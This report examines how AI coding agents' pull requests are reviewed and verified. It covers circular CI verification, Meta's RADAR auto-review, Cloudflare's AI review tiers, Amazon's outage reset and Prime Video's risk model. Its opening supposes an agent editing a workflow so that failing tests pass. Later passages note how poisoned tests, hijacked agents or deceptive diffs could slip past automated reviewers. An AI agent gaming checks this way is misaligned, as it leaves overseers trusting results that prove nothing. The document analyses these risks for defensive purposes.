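Suppose the shop's workflow runs 400 tests and the agent's new feature breaks three of them. The agent could fix the feature, but it could also edit the workflow to run only one folder of tests, or to let the job pass even when the test step fails. GitHub would run the edited workflow, so either edit could produce a green tick. That tick would show only that the edited workflow finished without reporting an error, and the original might still have failed.

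Soualhi and Suleiman call this circular verification. It can happen without gaming or an attack, such as when an agent narrows the tests only to make CI faster. A passing run still rules out some mistakes, such as a misspelt command that stops the workflow from starting, but it can't show that the workflow still checks everything it used to or requests only the credentials it needs.

The similar success rates Ghaleb reports may therefore mean that agents edit workflows competently, or that some of their edits made the checks easier to pass. Ghaleb also suggests that the CI changes, such as adding a new workflow, may have been simpler than other changes.

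To get independent evidence, the shop could run the old workflow on the new code and compare how many tests the old and new workflows ran. This won't work for every change. A new version of a programming language, for example, may need a new workflow, and then somebody has to read the edit. Soualhi and Suleiman recommend requiring a code owner's approval for changes to workflow files and turning off automatic merging for any pull request that touches them.

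Checks can miss a lot even when they haven't been edited. *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests* (2026) examined 4,882 pull requests in Java and Python projects and found that agents changed tests in only 49.6% of those that changed code. When agents changed both, their tests increased coverage (the share of the changed code that tests run) in 35.9% of the Java pull requests and 22.5% of the Python ones. Error-handling code went untested most often, and a build can pass without running it.

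*Testing with Coding Agents* (Milanese, 2026) compared 114,134 merged pull requests from 391 Java projects, some by people alone and others by people working with agents. Those involving agents added tests more often but changed or deleted existing ones less often. This is some evidence that agents don't regularly weaken old tests to get their code accepted, though it can't rule out individual cases.

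Cynthia, Das and Roy (2026), in *Are We All Using Agents the Same Way?*, found that a project's less involved developers were more likely than its core developers to merge agents' work without running CI checks.

### Success rates are a poor way to rank agents

Published build success rates are too inconsistent to justify giving one agent's changes less review. Shah, Habib and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of AI Bots Footprints in GitHub Actions CI/CD Workflows*, analysed 61,837 runs triggered by agents' pull requests. Codex had the highest success rate (94.4%), followed by Copilot (93.3%), Devin (77.4%), Cursor (72.4%) and Claude Code (64.9%). But in Ghaleb's study, Codex had the lowest rate, at 64%.

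Both studies started from AIDev, so the disagreement probably comes from how they selected runs. Shah and colleagues counted 180 runs for Codex, 37 for Claude Code and 43,852 for Devin. They also found that projects with more agent pull requests tended to have lower success rates. Agents may cause more failures in those projects, or the projects may have more demanding tests.

### Reviewers and security-related changes

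Reviewers may be more careful when a change is obviously sensitive. In *Security in the Age of AI Teammates*, Siddiq, Zhao and colleagues (2026) ran a keyword search on the same 33,596 pull requests as Rabbi and colleagues, then selected 1,293 security-related ones by hand. Developers merged 61.5% of the security-related pull requests they closed, compared with 77.3% of agents' other pull requests. The security-related ones had an average of 2.5 review comments, compared with 1.0 for the others, and took a median of 3.9 hours to close, compared with about seven minutes.

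Size accounts for much of the difference in merge rates between security-related pull requests and others. Siddiq and colleagues divided the pull requests into three groups by description length. In the short and medium groups, security-related changes merged about as often as others, at around 86% and 84%. In the long group, 53.4% of security-related changes merged, compared with 60.2% of the rest. Three-quarters of the security-related changes were in this group, where merge rates were lower for all changes. But description length is a rough measure of size, because some agents write long descriptions of small changes.

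People's security-related changes also merged less often than their other changes, at 79.2% compared with 83.5%. Siddiq and colleagues interpret the larger gap for agents as a sign of extra caution about AI-written security code. The comparison doesn't adjust for the size of the changes, so it is much weaker evidence than it first appears.

Changes to security settings and compliance files closed fastest, with a median of 52 minutes, while new security features took almost ten hours. A new login system gives reviewers more to discuss than a changed setting. But a one-line settings change can widen someone's permissions, and closing time doesn't show whether anyone noticed.

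### Review since mid-2025

The most recent figures show much more human review of agents' work. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, traced pull requests in 2,860 projects up to February 2026. The share of agents' merged pull requests with no human review fell from more than 50% in mid-2025 to about 12%, slightly below the steady rate of about 14% for people's pull requests. The median time to merge agents' pull requests also rose, from about 20 minutes in May 2025 to two or three hours in early 2026.

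Silent merges didn't necessarily fall to 12%, because Agarwal and colleagues count a pull request as reviewed even if only its author commented, whereas Soualhi and Suleiman exclude the author. Over the whole period, the author was the only human reviewer on an average of 40.1% of a project's agent pull requests and 21.5% of its human-written ones.

Who counts as the author is also debatable. The developer who asked for the change is a separate reviewer if the agent is the author, but is checking their own work if the agent is only a tool. Agarwal and colleagues found that the choice between these definitions can by itself determine whether agents' changes appear to get more or less independent review than people's. The right definition depends on the risk being considered, because a developer who reads the code carefully can catch a malicious line added by a hijacked agent but may not notice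 a mistake that began with their own misunderstanding of the task.

Review also varied with the type of change. In projects that merged some pull requests without review, nobody reviewed 69% of agents' test changes, 41% of their refactoring (reorganising code without changing what it does) and 25% of their bug fixes. For people's changes of the same types, the rates were between 8% and 14%. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that projects skip review where they perceive less risk. That is reasonable when the risk is a mistake that would affect customers, but code in a test can also steal any credential available to the job that runs it. Developers seem to judge these changes by the purpose of the files rather than by what the code can access when it runs.

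Reviewers may not become more careful as they gain experience with agent pull requests. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten of them in 2025. As these reviewers gained experience, the share of their reviews that were approvals rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, and they left 22% fewer comments on specific lines. In the same projects, approval of people's changes fell over the period. Yu and colleagues think habit is the most likely explanation, because the reviewers who became more approving also tended to comment less. But the agents also improved during 2025, and the study didn't measure code quality, so it can't show how much of the added trust was deserved.

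## Meta's tiered review and its results

In open projects, reviewers mostly decide for themselves how closely to read an agent's work. Meta has set rules for this. Its RADAR system (Risk Aware Diff Auto Review) ranks changes by risk and merges some of them without human review. Meta calls a pull request a "diff" and merging it "landing". Adams and colleagues described RADAR in May 2026, in the most detailed account so far of a tiered review system in use.

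Meta built RADAR because its developers were producing code faster than their colleagues could review it. In one year the number of diffs per developer rose by 51%, and AI agents accounted for more than 80% of the increase. People's diffs also roughly doubled in length. The share of diffs reviewed within 24 hours was falling, and some large groups had thousands waiting.

### How a diff passes through RADAR

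RADAR first sorts diffs by who or what wrote them. Many come from codemods, programs that make the same kind of edit throughout a codebase, such as replacing an outdated function. If a codemod follows fixed rules, engineers approve it once, and its diffs need no individual risk score or AI review. RADAR assesses every diff from a codemod that uses a language model, because those edits can vary.

Other diffs come from RACER, Meta's AI tool for routine code maintenance, which was landing about 3,000 a week at the time of the study. RACER works from runbooks, prepared prompts for particular jobs such as deleting unused code. RADAR evaluates each runbook on its own record, so two runbooks that make identical edits can get different treatment. Over the previous 60 days, a runbook must have caused no production incidents, had few reverts and few rejections by people, and landed a minimum number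 of diffs. Meta permanently bars some runbooks that have caused incidents or work on sensitive code.

RADAR then sends a diff to a person, whatever its source, if it touches open-source code, code that needs extra reviews, or code covered by the Sarbanes–Oxley Act, a US law on financial reporting. For diffs written by people, the author must also have a suitable job or more than ten diffs in the past year, and must belong to an on-call rotation, a group whose members take turns responding to failures. Interns must have worked at Meta for at least 60 days. RADAR also rejects diffs that contain certain phrases or change certain files.

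The next check is the Diff Risk Score, which comes from a model that mainly predicts production incidents. Each source has a threshold. For example, a threshold of 20% admits only diffs that the model ranks among the safest fifth.

| Source of the diff | Usual risk threshold | Main condition on the source |
|---|---|---|
| Codemod with fixed rules | None | Engineers have approved the codemod |
| Codemod that uses a language model | Safest 20% | Engineers have approved its configuration |
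| Runbook on Meta's approved list | Safest 50% | Clean 60-day record; daily cap |
| Other runbook | Safest 20% | Clean 60-day record; daily cap |
| Person | Safest 5% | Suitable role and an on-call rotation |

Each runbook has a daily cap of between 10 and 2,000 diffs, which limits how far errors from one faulty prompt can spread before somebody notices. People face the strictest threshold, probably because a runbook repeats one narrow job while a person might change anything.

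A language model then reads the diff. It can accept the diff only if its confidence is at least 8 out of 10 and it finds only safe kinds of change, such as formatting, comments, extra logging or the removal of unused code. Any sign of risk, such as a logic error or an exposed secret, sends the diff to a person. In another passage, Adams and colleagues say that the model can also accept changes to the program's behavior if it judges them correct and low-risk.

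The final step, which Adams and colleagues call deterministic validation, runs automatic checks with fixed rules. If a diff from an automated source passes everything, RADAR lands it after a delay during which a person can still reject it. A person's diff goes through two rounds. If it passes the first, the author can land it immediately and have a colleague review it afterwards. If it also passes the second, stricter round, it no longer needs that later review. The author can still choose to wait for a human reviewer.

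Organisations within Meta can change these settings. Adams and colleagues report that one, which they call OrgA, set its threshold for automated diffs so loosely that it effectively bypassed the risk score and relied on the AI reviewer. But they also describe OrgA as using the 50% and 20% thresholds for runbooks, so it is unclear how many of the diffs in the results had to pass a meaningful risk threshold.

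### Two rules about tests

The AI reviewer classifies added tests as a safe change. But RADAR doesn't automatically land diffs from a runbook with "test" in its name, because Meta wants people to oversee changes to its test infrastructure.

These rules can be consistent, since adding a test is less likely to hide a fault than editing an old test or the system that runs the tests. However, a runbook's name only roughly indicates what it does. A runbook called "raise coverage" might qualify even if it writes hundreds of tests, while one that only corrects spelling in test comments might not.

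Neither rule covers what a test can access when it runs, so RADAR would depend on the AI reviewer to catch a new test that reads a cloud key. RACER also runs verification steps in a sandbox before it submits a diff, so its code may have run before the review.

### From code freezes to a risk score

Meta developed the risk score for code freezes, such as the one over Black Friday weekend. At first, Meta stopped nearly all changes during a freeze. It later asked an expert in each area to list the folders and files where changes seemed most dangerous, and blocked or questioned only diffs that touched those files or folders.

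The experts' lists did only modestly better than chance. Mockus, Abreu and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Risk Models to Improve Productivity for Effective Code Un-Freeze at Scale*, checked them against past incidents and found that they would have stopped 27.3% of all diffs and 38% of those that caused incidents. Stopping the same number of diffs at random would have caught about 27.3% of the harmful ones.

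A statistical model that scored each diff separately would have caught 60.8% while stopping the same number. It used facts such as the size of the change, the author's experience and whether an earlier diff to the same file had caused an incident, which was the strongest predictor. A simpler model that used only information about the files caught 56%. A file's location or identity can therefore be a strong indicator of risk, but here its history predicted risk better than an expert's opinion of its folder.

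Abreu, Murali and colleagues (2024) describe the next version in *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk*. They started with a language model already trained on Meta's code and past diffs, then trained it further on diffs labeled 1 if the diff had caused an incident and 0 if it hadn't. For a new diff, the model reads the title, the code changes and the author's test plan, and the risk score is the probability it assigns to label 1.

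Only 1,981 of the 855,282 training diffs (0.23%) had caused an incident, which made incidents hard to learn from. Abreu and colleagues therefore adjusted the training data to include five harmless diffs for every harmful one, but left the test data unchanged. In the test data, stopping the riskiest 10% of diffs would have caught 42.3% of those that caused incidents, compared with 27.9% for the older statistical model then in use. Stopping the riskiest half would have caught 88.5%, compared with 84.6%.

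Meta had unusually good data for this work because its staff investigate every incident and record which diff, if any, triggered it. Most researchers have to guess from later repairs. A small company could not easily copy the method. If the online shop landed 2,000 diffs a year and 0.23% of them caused incidents, it would have about five examples a year to learn from.

The score seemed to work well during freezes. In the winter 2023 freeze, Meta initially stopped only 16% of diffs, and let about a third of those land after the developer gave a reason. Compared with the previous winter, 42% more diffs landed and incidents fell by 52%, though other changes at Meta between the two winters may have contributed. According to Meta (2025), the company had 19 uses for its risk tools by August 2025, including choosing which tests to run and who should review a diff.

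RADAR uses a low score to help decide whether a colleague needs to review a diff at all. During a freeze, Meta used a low score to let through diffs it would otherwise have held back, and a colleague had usually already reviewed those diffs.

### The reported results

Adams and colleagues report that RADAR reviewed 535,290 diffs, up to 25,000 a day, and landed 331,720 of them. Its diffs had one third the revert rate and one fiftieth the production incident rate of other diffs. The paper doesn't give the number of reverts or incidents behind these ratios.

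Both rates are shares of the diffs that RADAR reviewed, 38% of which it didn't land. Some of those may never have landed, and so could not have caused an incident. If every incident and revert came from the 331,720 diffs that RADAR landed, the rates per landed diff would be 1.6 times as high. The incident rate would then be about 1/31 of the rate for other diffs, and the revert rate just over half of the rate for other diffs. The correction would be smaller if people later landed many of the remaining diffs.

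Engineers revert a diff when they decide it shouldn't have landed, or as a precaution. A revert rate of one third suggests that RADAR's diffs contained more mistakes than the incident rate alone would indicate, but that most of these mistakes did little damage.

Adams and colleagues say that RADAR cut the median time to close a diff by "over 330%", but a cut can't exceed 100%. They may mean that diffs with human review took 330% longer, or 4.3 times as long, which would make RADAR's cut about 77%. They don't give the times, so this is a guess. The paper also reports a 35% cut in the median time that diffs spent waiting for and undergoing review. Both figures compare RADAR's diffs with human-reviewed ones, which were probably harder to review.

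Meta relaxed a risk threshold to admit the safest 50% of diffs instead of the safest 25%. Adams and colleagues conclude that the change increased automation "without degrading safety". They report that RADAR now approves 60.31% of eligible diffs, but they don't give the earlier approval rate. They also don't separate the incident and revert rates for the 535,290 diffs into before and after the change, so incidents could have become more common without this showing in the published figures.

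### How much selection alone could explain

RADAR selects diffs that a model predicts are safe. If those predictions are better than chance, the selected diffs will cause fewer incidents than others even if RADAR's own review prevents none.

Adams and colleagues illustrate the score's accuracy with an example in which the riskiest 10% of diffs cause 60% of incidents. Those diffs cause incidents at 6 times the average rate (0.6/0.1) and the other 90% at 0.44 times the average rate (0.4/0.9), so the risky group's rate is 13.5 times that of the rest. This difference comes entirely from sorting the diffs by risk, and it would appear even if both groups got the same review.

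The table repeats the calculation with the results that Abreu and colleagues measured for their best model.

| Diffs in the risky group | Share of incidents they cause | Rate among the rest, compared with the average | Risky group's rate, compared with the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Riskiest 10% (Adams and colleagues' example) | 60% | 0.44 | 13.5 times |
| Riskiest 5% (measured) | 26.2% | 0.78 | 6.7 times |
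| Riskiest 10% (measured) | 42.3% | 0.64 | 6.6 times |
| Riskiest 50% (measured) | 88.5% | 0.23 | 7.7 times |

At the measured accuracy, the safer half of diffs would have about one eighth the incident rate of the riskier half. A ratio of one fiftieth would require the riskier half to cause 98% of all incidents, so the 2024 version of the score probably couldn't explain the whole difference.

But the score is only one of RADAR's filters. The AI reviewer favours changes to comments and formatting, which would rarely break a live service even unreviewed. Meta also removes runbooks that cause incidents, and the score may have improved since 2024. Together, these filters could plausibly account for a ratio of one fiftieth. Adams and colleagues don't report how much each filter contributes, so the ratio can't show whether RADAR reviews code better or worse than a person does.

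RADAR also makes its comparison group riskier on average, because it takes easy diffs out of the ordinary review queue. The ratio between the two groups can therefore improve even if RADAR's own diffs cause incidents as often as before.

The 60-day record may be a weak filter for runbooks that have landed few diffs. In Abreu and colleagues' test data, about 0.17% of diffs caused an incident. At that rate, a runbook of average safety would land 100 diffs without an incident about 84% of the time. A clean record is much stronger evidence for a runbook that has landed several thousand diffs, but the paper doesn't give the minimum number of diffs Meta requires.

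In earlier work at Meta, Mockus and colleagues found that diffs with more reviewers, and diffs to code with more thorough tests, were more likely to cause incidents. They explain that engineers add reviewers and tests where they already expect trouble. The finding therefore doesn't mean that review causes incidents, and Meta avoided deploying a model that seemed to advise developers to do less review. For the same reason, a low incident rate among diffs that skipped human review doesn't show that skipping it was harmless.

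Adams and colleagues acknowledge that Meta didn't assign diffs to RADAR at random, that the rules changed during the study, and that their incident comparison is "not a causal estimate". They also note that engineers may fix a fault without recording an incident, and may blame the wrong diff when several land close together. Still, they conclude in their abstract that this kind of automation can relieve reviewers "without compromising production safety", which is a stronger claim than their comparison supports.

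Meta's results may not carry over to other companies either. Meta has extensive automated testing and releases changes in stages, so it has several chances to catch a bad diff after RADAR accepts it. A team without these safeguards could have more incidents with the same thresholds.

### Would a person have caught the incidents?

A footnote contains the most direct evidence on skipping human review. Experts examined every incident from RADAR's diffs, and "none were deemed to have been detected by a human reviewer". The wording is awkward, but it appears to mean that a reviewer would not have caught any of them. If so, requiring human review would not have prevented those incidents, regardless of how RADAR selected its diffs.

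This finding rests on the judgement of Meta's own experts, probably about a small number of cases. If other diffs caused incidents at the 0.17% rate from the 2024 test data, one fiftieth of that rate would mean about 18 incidents among 535,290 diffs. The experts also knew what had gone wrong, and hindsight usually makes a fault look easier to spot. That would have biased them towards saying that a reviewer could have caught it, so their contrary conclusion is somewhat more convincing.

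The experts examined incidents but not reverts. A reviewer might have stopped many of the diffs that engineers later reverted. Review also helps colleagues learn how the code works, a benefit that an incident count doesn't measure. Adams and colleagues think the time saved is currently worth the loss of shared knowledge, partly because RADAR's diffs differ from those that people usually review. They warn that this could change as RADAR handles more diffs.

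### What a score trained on incidents may miss

According to Abreu and colleagues, Meta's definition of an incident includes outages and serious problems with privacy, security, pricing or billing, so a leaked key could count. But unless somebody notices the leak and traces it to a diff, that diff goes into the training data with the label 0, as an example of a harmless change. The same is true of a diff that introduces a login flaw no attacker has found yet.

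Even the leaks that Meta detects would probably be a small fraction of the 1,981 incidents in the 2024 training data. A model that reads code may still recognise a line that prints a password, but its training rewards it for predicting the most common kinds of incident, which may look nothing like credential theft.

Some patterns in incident data could also be misleading for code that runs before review. Mockus and colleagues' model predicted lower risk for diffs that changed only recently created files. They reasoned that live services were unlikely to use entirely new code straight away. This makes sense for production code, but not for new tests and workflows, which can run without a live service calling them.

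Configuration changes are another gap. Meta says they are a large cause of its incidents, though code changes cause more than any other category. Its separate models for configuration changes were at an earlier stage of development in 2025. A team that wanted a similar score for its CI workflows would need a record of past problems with them, and incidents in live services would provide few examples.

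In addition to using the score, RADAR has an AI reviewer that looks for exposed secrets, database commands that an attacker could alter, and ways around a login check. Adams and colleagues don't report how often the reviewer finds these problems, or how it performs on diffs written to deceive it. An attacker who could influence an approved runbook would start with its clean record and generous 50% threshold.

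### A randomised trial of extra review

Meta has tested the opposite policy, giving risky diffs more review, in a much stronger experiment. In *Code Reviewer Recommendation for High Risk Diffs at Scale*, Paraspatki, Reznicek and colleagues took 15,794 diffs that the score ranked among the riskiest 5% and randomly split them into two groups. One group went through ordinary review. For the other, the system assigned an additional reviewer and warned authors who tried to land a diff without approval from that reviewer or another recommended one. Authors could dismiss the warning by giving a reason.

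Extra review led reviewers to leave 6.2% more comments and authors to abandon 13.1% more diffs. The share of diffs whose final version fell below the high-risk threshold rose by 9.6%. These are relative increases, and the paper doesn't give the underlying rates. The time from publishing a diff to closing it rose by only 0.45%.

Because the assignment was random, selection can't explain these differences. But the trial didn't measure whether incidents fell. A lower final score is only the model's rating of the revised diff, and an author who wants to clear a warning may make changes that lower the score without making the code safer. Paraspatki and colleagues say these improvements may not fully translate into fewer incidents.

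Meta could test RADAR in a similar way by sending a random half of the diffs RADAR approves to human reviewers. These diffs rarely cause incidents, so detecting a doubling of the incident rate would take more than a million diffs, based on the rough rate calculated in the footnote. That is several times the number RADAR had landed when Adams and colleagues wrote, though at RADAR's peak volume the trial might take only a few months. Reverts are more common, so a difference in those would show up sooner.

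### Incidents across the company

Incidents at Meta rose overall while RADAR's incident rate was low. KIberblick's *220 Prozent mehr Code, 36 Prozent mehr Features* (2026), a German summary of a Reuters investigation, compares internal figures with those from a year earlier. Code changes to internal platforms and infrastructure rose by 220%, while changes that reached users as new or improved features rose by 36%. Major technical and security incidents rose by 40%, and the time employees spent fixing them rose by 70%.

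These figures don't show that RADAR caused the increase, and RADAR's diffs may have contributed almost nothing to it. The incident rate per diff can also be misleading. If the figures cover roughly the same work, incidents per diff fell by more than half, but incidents per new feature hardly changed. AI agents can lower the rate per diff by producing many small, harmless diffs, even if the number of failures users experience keeps rising.

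## Tiered policies at Cloudflare and Amazon, and risk prediction at Prime Video

Few companies have enough past incidents to train a risk score like Meta's. Cloudflare, which runs a network that protects and speeds up websites, uses a much simpler rule that any team could copy. Amazon tightened review of its main shopping systems after outages in March 2026 and reportedly planned a rule for AI-assisted changes. Amazon's streaming service, Prime Video, has tested whether a model can predict failures from the code alone.

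### Cloudflare's rule

When a Cloudflare engineer opens a merge request (GitLab's name for a pull request), a CI job starts an AI review. A coordinating model launches specialised AI reviewers, discards duplicate and doubtful findings, and posts a single comment. The coordinating model can approve or block the merge request. Cloudflare says the system doesn't replace human review, but doesn't say whether every tier also needs a person's approval.

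The tier determines which AI reviewers run. In the simplified version of the rule that Cloudflare published, a change gets the full tier, which runs every reviewer, if it touches more than 50 files or any security-sensitive path. These paths include anything under folders named auth/ or crypto/, and others that sound "even remotely security-related". Other changes that touch up to 20 files are trivial if they have up to 10 lines and lite if they have up to 100. All remaining changes are full, including a one-line edit repeated across 21 files.

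The table applies the rule to three ordinary changes, each to a handful of files.

| Change | Tier | AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| 4-line documentation fix | Trivial | A coordinator and one general code reviewer |
| 60-line feature | Lite | Four, including a coordinator and reviewers for code quality and documentation |
| 3-line change under auth/ | Full | At least seven, including reviewers for security, performance and releases |

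The trivial tier also uses a cheaper model as coordinator.

Cloudflare doesn't name CI workflows, build scripts or tests among its sensitive paths. If the online shop used this rule, the agent's two-line edit giving a cloud key to the test job would probably be classed as trivial. Cloudflare instructs its security reviewer to look for command injection, the flaw in Nx's title checker, but the full tier is the only one in which that reviewer is certain to run.

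Another AI reviewer in the same Cloudflare system does put workflow changes in its highest category, along with a new test framework or package manager. This reviewer checks whether a change makes the project's written instructions for coding agents out of date, and its highest category only leads to a recommendation to update the instructions.

### Files the AI reviewers never see

Before the review, a filter removes files that Cloudflare considers noise, including lock files (which record the exact version of every package a project uses), copies of outside code, and compressed scripts. Lock files can run to thousands of lines that no person wrote, so removing them saves money and keeps the reviewers' attention on other code. But lock files also determine which outside code a machine installs, so a team that copies this filter needs another tool to check them.

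The filter also removes generated files, which it identifies by markers in their first few lines. One marker is a comment that turns off a common JavaScript style checker, but programmers also put that comment in handwritten files. The AI reviewers could therefore miss code that a person or an agent wrote, whether or not anyone meant to hide it.

Cloudflare exempts database migrations from this part of the filter because migration tools often mark their files as generated, even though they contain changes that somebody needs to review. This is the clearest case of Cloudflare treating a file according to what it does when it runs. But the exemption doesn't raise the tier, so under the published rule a two-line migration that drops a column could still go to a single general reviewer.

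### The first month

Between 10 March and 9 April 2026, the system completed 131,246 reviews of 48,095 merge requests in 5,169 repositories. Merge requests averaged 2.7 reviews each because the system runs again when an engineer pushes a fix. The median review took 3 minutes and 39 seconds. Before the system was introduced, engineers often waited hours for a first review.

| Tier | Reviews | Share of reviews | Average cost |
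|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial | 24,529 | 19% | $0.20 |
| Lite | 27,558 | 21% | $0.67 |
| Full | 78,611 | 60% | $1.68 |

Most reviews were in the full tier, so the tiers saved less than the gap between 20 cents and $1.68 suggests. If every review had cost $1.68, the month's bill would have been about $220,000 instead of about $155,000, a saving of 29%. The real saving was probably lower, because small changes would cost less to review even with all seven agents.

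The reviewers reported 159,103 findings, or about 1.2 per review. Cloudflare deliberately kept the number low, partly by telling each reviewer what to ignore. Its table shows that 8.6% of the code quality reviewer's findings were critical (6,460 of 74,898), although Cloudflare says the security reviewer had the highest share, at 4%.

Engineers can force an approval by commenting "break glass", and they did so 288 times, equal to 0.6% of merge requests. This low rate is weak evidence that the findings were accurate, because engineers need the override only when the system blocks a change, and Cloudflare doesn't say how often that happened. An inaccurate finding also doesn't always require an override, since the system approves a change with a single warning and engineers can dismiss a finding by replying "won't fix".

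These figures measure cost, speed and the number of findings. Cloudflare hasn't reported how many findings were correct, how many led to a fix, or whether incidents fell. It also has no figures on flaws the lower tiers missed, which would be the most useful test of the rule. A team could get these figures by running the full set of reviewers on a random sample of trivial changes and counting the serious problems the smaller set missed.

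### Amazon's outages and the disputed sign-off

Amazon's shopping site had several outages in early March 2026. Canadian Occupational Safety's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages* reports that wrong delivery times at checkout on 2 March came with about 1.6 million errors and 120,000 lost orders, and that an outage on 5 March led to another 6.3 million lost orders.

Amazon discussed the outages at an operations meeting on 10 March. *'Proceed with caution'* (Rogelberg, 2026) cites a Financial Times report on an email about the meeting from Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president in charge of Amazon's e-commerce technology. Treadwell reportedly wrote that junior and mid-level engineers would need a more senior engineer to sign off on their AI-assisted changes.

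Amazon denies that this rule exists. It told Rogelberg that these engineers don't need senior approval for AI-assisted changes, and said publicly that reports of new approval requirements for engineers using AI are false. Treadwell may have proposed a rule that Amazon then dropped, or the newspaper may have misread his email. Either way, there is no evidence of how such a rule would have worked in practice.

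The role of AI in the outages is also disputed. Fortune (2026) reports that an internal document for the meeting first listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents since the third quarter of 2025. The Financial Times, which saw both versions, reports that the phrase was deleted before the meeting.

Amazon says only one of the incidents involved AI tools and none involved AI-written code. In that case, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon still calls the cause "unrelated to AI" and blames its own systems for letting a user error spread further than it should have. The newsletter Last Week in AWS was sarcastic about the distinction between writing bad code and giving bad advice.

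Amazon's statement covers outages in a single week, while the deleted phrase referred to several months. Amazon could be right about that week without having answered the claim about the longer pattern.

### The 90-day reset

The reset is less doubtful, though its details also come from internal documents that the press obtained. For 90 days, Amazon reportedly applied stricter rules to about 335 "Tier-1" systems, which directly affect shopping, ordering and payment. Engineers changing these systems had to get additional approvals, document their changes and pass automatic reliability checks. According to NDTV, Treadwell told staff that the temporary practices would add "controlled friction" to changes in the most important parts of the shopping service.

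The reported sign-off requirement depends on the author's rank and tools, while the reset depends on which system the change affects. A senior engineer who edited the payment service by hand would not need the sign-off, but the reset would still apply. A junior engineer who used AI to edit an internal report would need the sign-off, but the reset would apply only if the report belonged to a Tier-1 system.

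If the 90 days began around the time of the meeting, they ended in early June. There appears to be no public account of whether Amazon then lifted the rules, extended them or made some permanent, and Amazon has published no results. A fall in outages would not by itself have shown that reviewers were catching problems, because extra approvals and paperwork also reduce the number of changes engineers make.

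In October 2026, Amazon sent its software engineers a memo on how AI is changing their job. Terkowitz (2026) published the memo in *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer*. In it, Amazon urges engineers to adopt AI as soon as possible and prefers to judge them by long-term results. The memo does not present review tiers as the answer to AI-written code.

### Prime Video's prediction model

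Prime Video stops all releases during major live events, such as American football games, although only about 5% of its production commits (saved sets of changes) lead to a recorded incident. *Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features* (Kurup, Vyas and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model can identify the commits likely to cause incidents. The model is intended to flag changes for a person to check, not to block them.

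Prime Video's model uses 28 features of the code, including how many lines changed, how deeply conditions are nested, and how many style rules the code breaks. Unlike Meta's models, it doesn't use who wrote a change or what happened to the same files before. This avoids judging people by their records and lets a team use the model on a new project.

Kurup and colleagues used Amazon's incident reports to find 149 commits that had caused incidents, and added 2,831 that had not. They divided the data into ten parts, trained each model on nine and tested it on the tenth, and repeated this for every part. The best model caught 78.8% of the harmful commits, and 92.6% of the commits it flagged were harmful.

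The table converts these rates and those for other versions into approximate numbers of commits.

| Information or method used | Harmful commits caught, of 149 | False alarms, of 2,831 harmless commits |
|---|---|---|
| All features | 117 | 9 |
| Structure and complexity of the code only | 116 | 20 |
| Style faults and type of change only | 110 | 35 |
| Size of the change only | 91 | 77 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, asked to judge each commit | 116 | 623 |

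Size was the weakest group of features, and removing it from the full model made almost no difference. The size-only model was still much better than chance, since more than half of the commits it flagged were harmful, compared with 5% of all commits. The structural features also include the number of lines in the code, but not the number of lines changed, so the comparison doesn't fully separate size from complexity.

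The last row shows that asking a language model how risky a change is can produce many false alarms. Claude Sonnet 4.5 caught as many harmful commits as the model that used only structure and complexity, but it raised about 30 times as many false alarms, even though it had the extracted features and six labelled examples. Current models may do better, since Claude Sonnet 4.5 is an older model and Kurup and colleagues found that it outperformed its predecessor.

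Nobody has yet shown that the best model works this well on live releases. The ten parts mixed commits from different dates, so the model could be trained on later commits and tested on earlier ones. The harmful commits came from the 40 packages with the most incident-related changes, and the paper doesn't specify whether the harmless ones came from the same packages. If they didn't, the model may partly have learned to tell packages apart. The researchers also trained and tested a separate version on public data from 14 open-source projects. It caught 87.5% of the faulty commits, but 31% of its alarms were false.

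Kurup and colleagues planned to run the model silently during live events and compare its predictions with what happened. They also say their features should work on AI-written code, because a change's complexity doesn't depend on who wrote it. This is reasonable, but they didn't test it.

### The "unnamed company" and its false alarms

*A Preliminary Study on Explaining Risk of Code Changes* (Liu, Jabre and colleagues, July 2026) attributes its data to "FAANGCompany". It lists a Meta address for every author and uses Meta's Diff Risk Score, so it isn't independent evidence from another company.

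Liu and colleagues wanted to show engineers which part of a risky diff to look at, because a score alone doesn't show what to fix. They measured which parts of the text most influenced the model's attention, the mechanism that weights each piece of its input, and highlighted the blocks of code with the highest values. Experts had already marked the lines at fault in diffs that had caused outages.

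The two highest-ranked blocks included a faulty line in 53.85% of cases and made up about 26% of the changed lines. The paper doesn't give the sample size, but it was probably tiny, because most of the percentages match what 26 diffs would produce. Engineers who tried the tool sent 48 negative comments and 7 positive ones, though people with complaints are more likely to comment.

The study doesn't give a false-alarm rate for the risk score, but the outage rate and accuracy Meta has reported allow a rough estimate. Out of 10,000 diffs, about 20 would cause outages. Flagging the riskiest 1,000 would catch about 8 of them, so more than 99% of the flagged diffs would not cause outages.

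Prime Video's alarms look far more reliable than Meta's partly because harmful commits were 25 times as common in its data. But even at Meta's outage rate, Prime Video's model would catch about 16 of the 20 harmful diffs with only 33 false alarms, if its accuracy carried over. A gap this large is more likely due to an easier test than to a much better model.

Liu and colleagues also set the highlighting for test files to zero, because tests rarely cause outages. Some engineers complained that the tool still highlighted tests its filter had missed. The filter makes sense for outages, but if the concern is stolen credentials, it would direct reviewers away from code that may already have run on a machine with secrets.

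### What each scheme sorts by

The shop's two-line workflow edit lets every test in a job read a cloud key, and these schemes would treat that edit differently. The table includes Meta's RADAR for comparison.

| Scheme | Sorts by | Treatment of the workflow edit |
|---|---|---|
| Cloudflare's tiers | Lines, number of files, sensitive paths | Probably the lowest tier |
| Amazon's reported sign-off | Author's rank and use of AI | Senior approval only if the author is junior or mid-level and the team knows AI helped |
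| Amazon's reset | The system affected | Stricter checks if the edit counts as a change to a Tier-1 system |
| Prime Video's model | Complexity, style, type and size of the change | Untested, as the study covered only Java, Kotlin and TypeScript |
| Meta's RADAR | Source, track record, path and predicted incidents, plus an AI review | Depends mainly on who or what wrote it and whether the AI reviewer objects |

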